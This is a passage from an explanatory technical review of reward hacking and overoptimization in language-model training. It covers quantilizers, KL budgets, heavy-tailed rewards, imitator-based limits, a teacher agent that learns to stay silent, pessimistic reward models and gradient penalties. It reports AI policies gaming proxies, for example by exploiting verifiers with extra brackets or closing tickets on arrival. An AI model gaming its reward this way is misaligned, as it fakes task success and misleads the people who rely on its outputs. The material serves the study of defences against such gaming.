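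The cap on probabilities also limits expected harm. If the base distribution causes an average of $2 of hidden damage per task, a 1% quantilizer causes an average of at most $200. Taylor proved that no other method gets a higher expected score with the same guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee depends on the proxy's errors being mainly overestimates. If the proxy can miss unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, only exactly imitating the base distribution has a guarantee.

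Carey also tested approximate quantilizers in three simple games, training them to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one game, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers earned more true reward than ordinary reinforcement learners in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q at 1%, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

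### Choosing q and the base distribution

Developers could choose q by measuring how reliable the proxy is on ordinary actions. If its average error there is at most B, its average error under a quantilizer is at most B/q. Suppose that the proxy is wrong by 0.5 points on average:

| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 40 | 0.5 | 39.5 |
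| 10% | 55 | 5 | 50 |
| 1% | 62 | 50 | 12 |

The best q here is 10%. A more accurate proxy would justify a smaller q and therefore more optimization. But B is hard to measure. An error of a billion points on one action in a million adds 1,000 points to the average, but a test of 1,000 actions would almost certainly miss it. The method is more convincing when people can put a firm limit on the worst possible error.

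The choice of base distribution matters just as much. Taylor suggested using the actions a person would be likely to take. If a model predicts that person with near certainty, the system has little to choose from. Even a good imitation of a trusted person may also fail in unfamiliar situations. If the distribution is very broad, such as random sequences of actions, useful plans are extremely rare. If a system must choose from the best trillionth of plans to do anything useful, its guarantee allows a trillion times the damage expected under the base distribution.

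*Explained simply quantilizers*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a quantilizer is very unlikely to do anything extreme because it chooses among many mild actions and very few extreme ones. The argument holds only if extreme actions are rare as a group. If 1% of the base distribution is variants of one exploit, and they all outscore everything else, a 1% quantilizer will always choose one of them.

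Quantilizing each step separately can also fail to constrain a plan as a whole. If the base distribution gives each step of a ten-step plan a probability of 10%, the whole plan has a probability of one in ten billion. But if the system applies a 10% quantilizer at each step, and the planned step always scores highest, it will carry out the plan with certainty. Applying the quantilizer once to complete plans would keep the probability to at most one in a billion, but the system would then have to generate and score complete plans.

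Even that wouldn't help if the harmful plan were fairly common under the base distribution. Renting a server, copying files and starting a program are routine for a programmer, and so is doing them in sequence. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the system makes many decisions in a row. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for multi-step decisions. It generalizes a version of quantilization that assumes the harm from each decision is independent of the others, which fails when the harm comes from combining them.

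### Why a weaker penalty can first help and then hurt

The rise and fall in true value described earlier can also happen as a KL penalty weakens. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which we can call good, mediocre and hack. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The formula for π\* gives:

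| β | Good | Mediocre | Hack | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.55 |

The good output beats the mediocre one by 0.14, so even a fairly strong penalty lets the policy favour the good output. The hack beats the good output by only 0.02, and this small error has a large effect only when the penalty is weak.

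Other proxies produce different patterns. In a small model from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 under one proxy. Under another, which overrates an output that is easy to reach from the base model, true reward falls from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two other possible patterns, in which true reward rises throughout or falls at first and recovers later.

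### Measuring overoptimization in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall in language models. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled the better reply in each pair, and they trained smaller proxy models, with three million to three billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

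They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the base model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for a thousand samples. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

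The researchers fitted a and b separately for each method. Roughly, a measures the early gain and b measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, as outputs moved away from those used to train the proxy. The gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak under the first curve, and at about 7.4 times under the second. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

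Larger proxies and more training data both improved the gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. Some of its changes may have been unrelated to the reward, and Gao and colleagues warn that a very small, well-aimed change could also alter behaviour substantially. A given number of nats of KL therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under different methods.

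In Gao and colleagues' experiments, an explicit KL penalty increased the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments, but they caution that this result may depend on their training settings. The algorithm they used, Proximal Policy Optimization, also slowed the movement away from the base model even without an explicit penalty. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that restricting KL matters, but that it makes little difference whether a penalty or early stopping does so.

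The gold model was itself a neural network, so the experiment couldn't measure errors in human judgement. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems capable of doing so.

### Later tests of the curves

The same pattern appears in *direct alignment algorithms*, which train a language model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

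Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. They used best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and also reweighted the same samples using the formula for π\*. The two methods gave nearly the same result, with the peak gain growing in line with √(ln M). Without label noise, this curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

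Aouad and colleagues' theory explains why gains slow down. If true rewards follow a bell curve, a budget of K nats can raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations, so doubling the gain takes four times the budget. Gains can exceed this limit if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores are more common. The amount of data also limits gains, because a policy can reliably choose only the better replies that the comparisons let it identify. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. A thousand times as many comparisons would justify only about 6.9 more nats, which is also enough to bring an exploit a thousand times rarer within the budget. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

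## How a policy can stay close and still go wrong

A policy can stay very close to its base model and still go badly wrong, for two reasons. A KL budget limits how often the policy can produce outputs that the base model rarely produces, but not how much reward a rare output can earn. The budget also doesn't make the base model a faithful copy of the people whose writing it learned from.

### Rewards with heavy tails

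As before, the proxy is U = V + W, where V is the true value and W is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx). Height is light-tailed and wealth is heavy-tailed, which is why nobody is ten times as tall as average but some people are many thousands of times richer.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy's average true value stays close to the base model's despite the huge reward.

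Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the base model, which makes the average error 2. A policy chooses a threshold t and raises the probability of errors above it to 1/√t, otherwise keeping the original proportions. The last column gives the largest increase in average true value that any policy with the same KL divergence could achieve if true value follows a bell curve.

| Threshold t | Base probability of a larger error | New probability | Average error | KL (nats) | Largest possible gain in true value (standard deviations) |
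|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 22 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 202 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 2,002 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 | 20,002 | 0.0027 | 0.07 |

Making a rare output more common increases the KL divergence by roughly the output's new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability grew. From the top row to the bottom, that logarithm rises only from 6.9 to 27.6, while the errors become a million times larger. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the logarithm would grow about as fast as the error, and shifting toward rarer outputs would gain the policy nothing. With heavy tails, the constant Z in the formula for the best penalized policy is infinite, so no best policy exists, however strong the penalty.

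Such a policy would be hard to spot. In the bottom row, it behaves differently from the base model in only about one output in 10,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post explaining the result, says that someone who saw only the policy's actions might not be able to tell it from the base model.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow during training. Reinforcement learning would never sample an output with a base probability of one in 10 quadrillion unless smaller errors led towards it step by step. The top row is more realistic, because a training run could easily sample an error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

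### When the failure doesn't occur

If the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. This can fail if they are not independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for those within one standard deviation of average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, but the highest scores go almost entirely to middling outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores never raises the average true value by much more than one standard deviation.

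To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers tested two open ones, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one, Starling. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but a policy would be far more likely to produce text like Llama's than random tokens.

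They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored too highly. The highest-scoring one they found received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and was extremely improbable under the Llama model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by about 13 nats and gain about 0.02 points of reward. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

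These findings make catastrophic Goodhart an unlikely explanation for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in those reward models depended on true value, though they note that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Heavy tails are more likely when the reward comes from events in the world. Financial returns have them, and bugs in physics simulators can produce values thousands of times larger than normal. An agent rewarded for its wealth could earn an enormous average reward from a tiny chance of hacking its bank's records.

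A ceiling on the reward prevents unlimited gains. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), a lower ceiling had much the same effect as a KL penalty ten times stronger, reducing the proxy reward while improving the judged quality of the answers. But the one-in-a-million exploit described earlier had a reward of only 1, so bounded rewards don't prevent ordinary reward hacking. Bounding the reward can also introduce an error. If a trading agent's reward stops counting losses beyond a certain size, the agent has no reason to avoid larger ones.

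*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) measures distance with Rényi divergence instead of KL, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily. One version is the logarithm of the average ratio of new to old probability. By that measure, the distance is 4.6 nats in the top row of the table and 18.4 in the bottom row, so it increases as errors get rarer instead of decreasing. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence rules out unlimited reward for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, but none with tails as heavy as those in the table.

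### An imitator is not the person it imitates

Developers usually want a policy to stay close to what trustworthy people would do, but they can only measure its distance from a model that imitates those people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed that a policy can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people.

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so if two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other. KL divergence doesn't obey this inequality. Suppose an accountant never moves clients' money into a private account. A model that imitates the accountant moves it there with probability 0.005, because no finite set of records can prove that the true probability is zero. A third policy behaves exactly like the model.

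- The accountant's divergence from the model is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats.
- The policy's divergence from the model is zero.
- The policy's divergence from the accountant is infinite, because the policy sometimes does something the accountant never does.

Training an imitator makes the first of these numbers small. It heavily penalizes a model for ruling out actions that people take, but only slightly for leaving a little probability on actions they would never take. Reinforcement learning can then increase the probability of such an action if it earns a high reward.

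### Little constraint in new situations

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*, a prediction method that no real computer can fully carry out. The imitator considers every program that could have produced the behaviour seen so far, and gives a program of n bits an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. It then updates the weights as evidence arrives.

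Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. Suppose an event has just happened for the first time. For any target value below the best achievable, Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy expects to exceed the target while keeping its total divergence from the imitator below

K(event) + K(objective) + K(target × p) + d bits

where p is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant. The bound is low when the event and the objective are simple to describe.

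The proof can be illustrated with two hypotheses about the help desk's staff. The first is that they try to solve every problem. The second is that they do so until the first ticket written in Latin, and from then on close every ticket on arrival. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to write, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first. As long as no ticket is in Latin, both hypotheses fit the records equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.

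The imitator holds a version of this strange hypothesis for every sensible one. When a Latin ticket arrives, it therefore assigns a probability of at least about one in a million to closing every ticket from then on. A policy that copies the imitator until that point and then closes every ticket has a total divergence of at most 20 bits (13.9 nats), however many tickets follow. Copying adds no divergence, so the policy's full divergence allowance is still available when the Latin ticket arrives.

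More data about the staff doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen. Extra data leaves fewer simple events that would be new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

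Replacing KL divergence with *total variation distance*, another common measure, can be worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved between outcomes, regardless of how rare they were. Under a limit of 1%, a policy could put 1% of its probability on the highest-scoring action, even if the base model would never take it. A finite limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the base model.

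The theorem is a warning about good imitators in general, but it doesn't establish what budget would be dangerous for a real one. Cohen and colleagues call the constant d small. It covers the code for a search procedure and for updating beliefs, and if that code took even a few hundred bits, the bound would be more than a hundred nats. The argument also assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous and that the agent is clever enough to find a way to get it.

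### The teacher who stopped talking

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and served as the teacher's base model. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, which was higher for more positive replies. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens across both sides.

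The researchers first tried a standard KL penalty on each token but couldn't find a strength that worked. A weak penalty lost its effect once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept the agent from learning at all. So they built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained four agents with a budget of 10 nats, discarding one that had learned too little, and three with a budget of 20.

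The agents drifted towards saying nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to stay silent too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the teacher could fit in many more of them and collect a reward for each. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early on to establish the silence, which then took very little to continue. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With a budget of 10 nats, it used nearly all of it on the same change but only partly succeeded.

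GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. Each cell shows how often it chose the first agent over the second:

| Question | 20 nats v. base model | 10 nats v. base model | 20 nats v. 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 17.7% v. 82.3% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% v. 96.0% | 29.0% v. 71.0% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

A policy can stay within 10 nats of the base model and still always produce a pattern that the base model produces once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The agent was therefore probably further from real people than from the model that imitated them, as the theory predicts.

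The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour that the imitator hadn't ruled out, and reinforcement learning amplified it. But its simplicity had nothing to do with its high reward, so the experiment didn't test the claim that reward-maximizing strategies are simple in general. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the base model and the training were too weak to show the full failure. The outcome was bad rather than catastrophic, and it came from six agents on one task whose reward had an obvious loophole.

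### Total divergence and divergence per token

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total budgets the same, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although the lower divergence per token might have been expected to make the teacher behave more normally. Most of the teacher's divergence comes from the switch to silence, and in a longer conversation more of the text comes after the switch.

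An average per token hides the size of the total budget. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 both average 0.039 nats per token, but only the larger one allows a change that uses 15 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total.

This matters more as agents work for longer. At an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token, a task of 100,000 tokens reaches a total of 1,000 nats, enough for more than 70 switches to behaviours that the starting policy would choose one time in a million.

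A fixed total budget, whatever its size, cannot separate many small improvements from one large change for the worse. A harmless change, such as writing more politely, may use a little of the budget on every sentence, so a budget set for a short chat could prevent any useful improvement over a long task.

### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of base model, which gives low probability to any action when it is uncertain whether a person would take it. This *pessimistic imitator* keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

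Suppose one hypothesis about the help desk is that staff offer a refund 70% of the time and a repair 30% of the time, and another is that they offer a refund 60% of the time and a repair 40%. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it offers a refund 60% of the time, a repair 30% of the time, and asks for help the other 10%. When the Latin ticket arrives, the sensible hypothesis gives closing everything a probability of zero, so the imitator does too, as long as that hypothesis is in the set.

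If the set contains the true hypothesis, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. For any policy π, it follows that

KL(π‖imitator) ≥ KL(π‖person)

so a policy within a given budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. The true hypothesis stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for inclusion is low enough. Earlier work by Cohen and colleagues proved that requests for help become rare over time, because the cubes of their probabilities add up to a finite total.

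Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this method. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The method would also need people available to answer questions, and it could prevent a system from using good strategies that no person would think of.

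*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies pessimism to an agent's rewards instead. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as a large negative number, such as −100. An agent that already earns 0.9 per step can gain at most 0.1 per step from a new plan, so it would reject any plan with more than about a 0.1% chance of leading to a permanent reward of −100. If its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times to show the agent other strategies, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million.

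Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, nearly all the time, and that it won't be the first to cause any sufficiently simple kind of event. The agent is theoretical, and nobody could run it exactly. It is also only as safe as its mentors.

### Pessimistic reward models

A more practical remedy is to leave the base model alone and try to make the reward more reliable. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) started with an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons, then trained it further in rounds. In each round, they drew 64 replies from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. They then adjusted the reward model to lower the scores of these top replies relative to ordinary ones, while still training it to agree with the human comparisons. This reduces high scores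 that the data don't support.

They used the result to train a model with one billion parameters to summarize posts from Reddit. Another language model judged how often its summaries beat those written by people:

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

Removing the KL penalty was disastrous with the ordinary reward model but helped with the pessimistic one, and the policy then did well even at 114 nats from its starting point. A policy can therefore move far from the base model without harm if the reward remains accurate there. The pessimistic reward model beat the ordinary one with a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points, but the gap was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3 against 91.8. The models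 were small and the tasks simple, and the method's theoretical guarantee holds only for behaviour that the comparison data cover well.

### Penalizing steep gradients

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the steepness of the reward. Training then maximizes

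J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where ‖∇J(θ)‖ is the length of the gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that exploits often sit on narrow peaks. If a few extra brackets turn a failing answer into a top-scoring one, the score has changed far more than the answer's quality, so it must be wrong somewhere nearby. The penalty steers training towards broad, flat regions, with no restriction on how far they are from the base model.

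The method works out the penalty's effect by calculating the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, and calculating the gradient again. In one setup this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which made little difference because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

The researchers compared the methods on general instructions, scored by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers, and on school-level maths problems, scored by accuracy.

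| Task and source of reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, rule-based checker | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Maths, language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
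| | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty did best in every comparison, and its advantage was largest when a weak language model judged the maths. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to exploit that judge by adding extra brackets and made-up formatting tags, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. With the rule-based checker, which is harder to exploit, the smaller model did worse with the KL penalty than with no penalty.

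Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty with a moving reference point, periodically replacing the base model with the current policy. In a summarization task, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. This method did slightly better than the gradient penalty when the reward model was most accurate, but worse when it was weak.

The method depends on exploits being steep. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a flat region where the reward is consistently wrong, although they saw no case of this. The help desk's plan 10 might lie in such a region, since closing a ticket on arrival scores well however the software words its message. Li, Pandey and Chen found that exploits that work on every prompt were the hardest to train away, and these could be flat too.

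## How far reinforcement learning moves language models

Many developers of reasoning models now use a very weak KL penalty or none, so little in the objective keeps the policy near its base model. These models learn mainly from *verifiable rewards*, which are scores that a verifier gives their answers to maths or coding problems. Researchers disagree about how far this training moves a model. Some think it only raises the probability of answers that the base model could already give, an effect often called *sharpening*. Others think it can produce new strategies.

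### One attempt or many

Both sides rely on a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on a test. Training raises that chance to 90% on six out of ten problems and lowers it to zero on the other four.

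| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
| 16 | 81% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

The trained model is far more accurate on a single attempt, but there are now problems it never solves. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model succeeds in one attempt, while pass@k with a large k shows which problems it can still solve given many attempts.

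Pass@k counts a lucky guess as a success if the verifier checks only the final answer. It also counts solved problems rather than ways of solving them, so it would not detect a new exploit on a problem that the base model could already solve without one.

### The case for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests used Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and six sets of problems. The trained models did better when allowed one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success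 rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% for a single attempt, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern also appeared in coding, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked only two problems.

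Changing the algorithm made little difference. The researchers tried six, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. *Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, did raise pass@k at every k they tested. The base model was therefore limited by what it had learned so far, and a network of its size could learn more.

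Part of the loss may come from the objective. Ordinary training rewards each attempt separately, so it gives no extra reward for preserving a second way of solving a problem or a rare success on a different one. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how to adapt standard methods to reward success across k attempts instead.

### Longer training

The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, several of them at NVIDIA. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for much longer than usual and on more kinds of tasks. They argued that it could then solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

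A separate NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes a similar run from the same starting model. The run used about 136,000 tasks and 16,000 GPU hours. Average pass@1 improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These are large gains, but pass@1 doesn't measure whether the model learned anything new.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested the released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of the ProRL researchers were among them. Here are some results for the first version:

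| Task | Attempts per problem | Base model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024, a maths competition | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

Across all the tests, ProRL's second version solved 48 problems that the base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Of the 48, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts shown.

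Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. A model with a one-in-8,192 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 8,192 attempts about 37% of the time. But if training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. The results suggest that ProRL enabled the model to solve some new problems, but cost it the ability to solve a larger number of others.

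Wu and colleagues also followed a shorter training run over time. On a set of olympiad problems, the number of newly solved problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. More training therefore doesn't always broaden what a model can do. ProRL's wider range of tasks may have mattered as much as its longer training, and these comparisons can't separate the two effects.

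### Strategies that the starting model almost never uses

It is hard to prove that a behaviour is new when nobody can inspect everything the base model learned. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this problem by creating all the training data from scratch. The model learned to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, such as turning "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens.

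The harder strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which combines the two rules above. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

Training first made the single-rule steps more reliable. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so invalid shortcuts could also earn it, but they stayed rare. The researchers attribute this to the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem and makes steps that are more common in failures less likely. A simpler method that only imitated successful attempts copied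 many more invalid shortcuts. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, when it learned to simplify logic circuits.

This is good evidence against the strongest sharpening claim, that training can never make a model solve problems it practically couldn't solve before. But the new strategies were combinations of steps the model already knew. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts at a given problem is also compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 340, at 95% confidence.

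The staged learning suggests why sampling from the base model can underestimate how far long training will move the model. Each rewarded step can make the next one more common, as with the exploits described earlier.

### Why learning from its own samples keeps a model close

Reinforcement learning can stay fairly close to the base model even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning by training a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

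The loss of earlier abilities correlated closely with the KL divergence between the base and trained models on the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in this loss, while measures of weight change explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also traced the sparse weight updates described earlier to rounding in a low-precision number format. With more precise numbers, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

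To find the cause, they compared four training methods that differed in whether the model learned from its own samples and whether it learned from wrong answers, and found that only the source of the samples mattered. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion and found that refreshing the samples once per pass through the data could be enough to reduce forgetting substantially.

The theory behind this is simple. Suppose that the base model passes the verifier with probability q. Of all the policies that always pass, the closest to the base model is the one that keeps only its passing answers, in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the base model is

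−ln q

or 0.7 nats if the base model passes half the time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training ends at the closest perfect policy that the network can represent.

The solution closest to the base model may involve cheating. Suppose the base model gives the right answer 1% of the time and an exploit that fools the verifier 3% of the time. The closest policy that always passes uses the exploit 75% of the time and is 3.2 nats from the base model, while a policy that always gives the right answer is 4.6 nats away. A preference for nearby solutions therefore favours cheating in this case, although it also protects the model's earlier abilities.

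### How training on one task narrows another

Average scores can also hide what a model has lost on tasks outside its training. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions, such as limits on length or format. For one of them, Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, rose by 6.5 percentage points, but best@32, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts, fell by 9.8 points. After training, more prompts had either 32 successes or none. The other model showed the same pattern.

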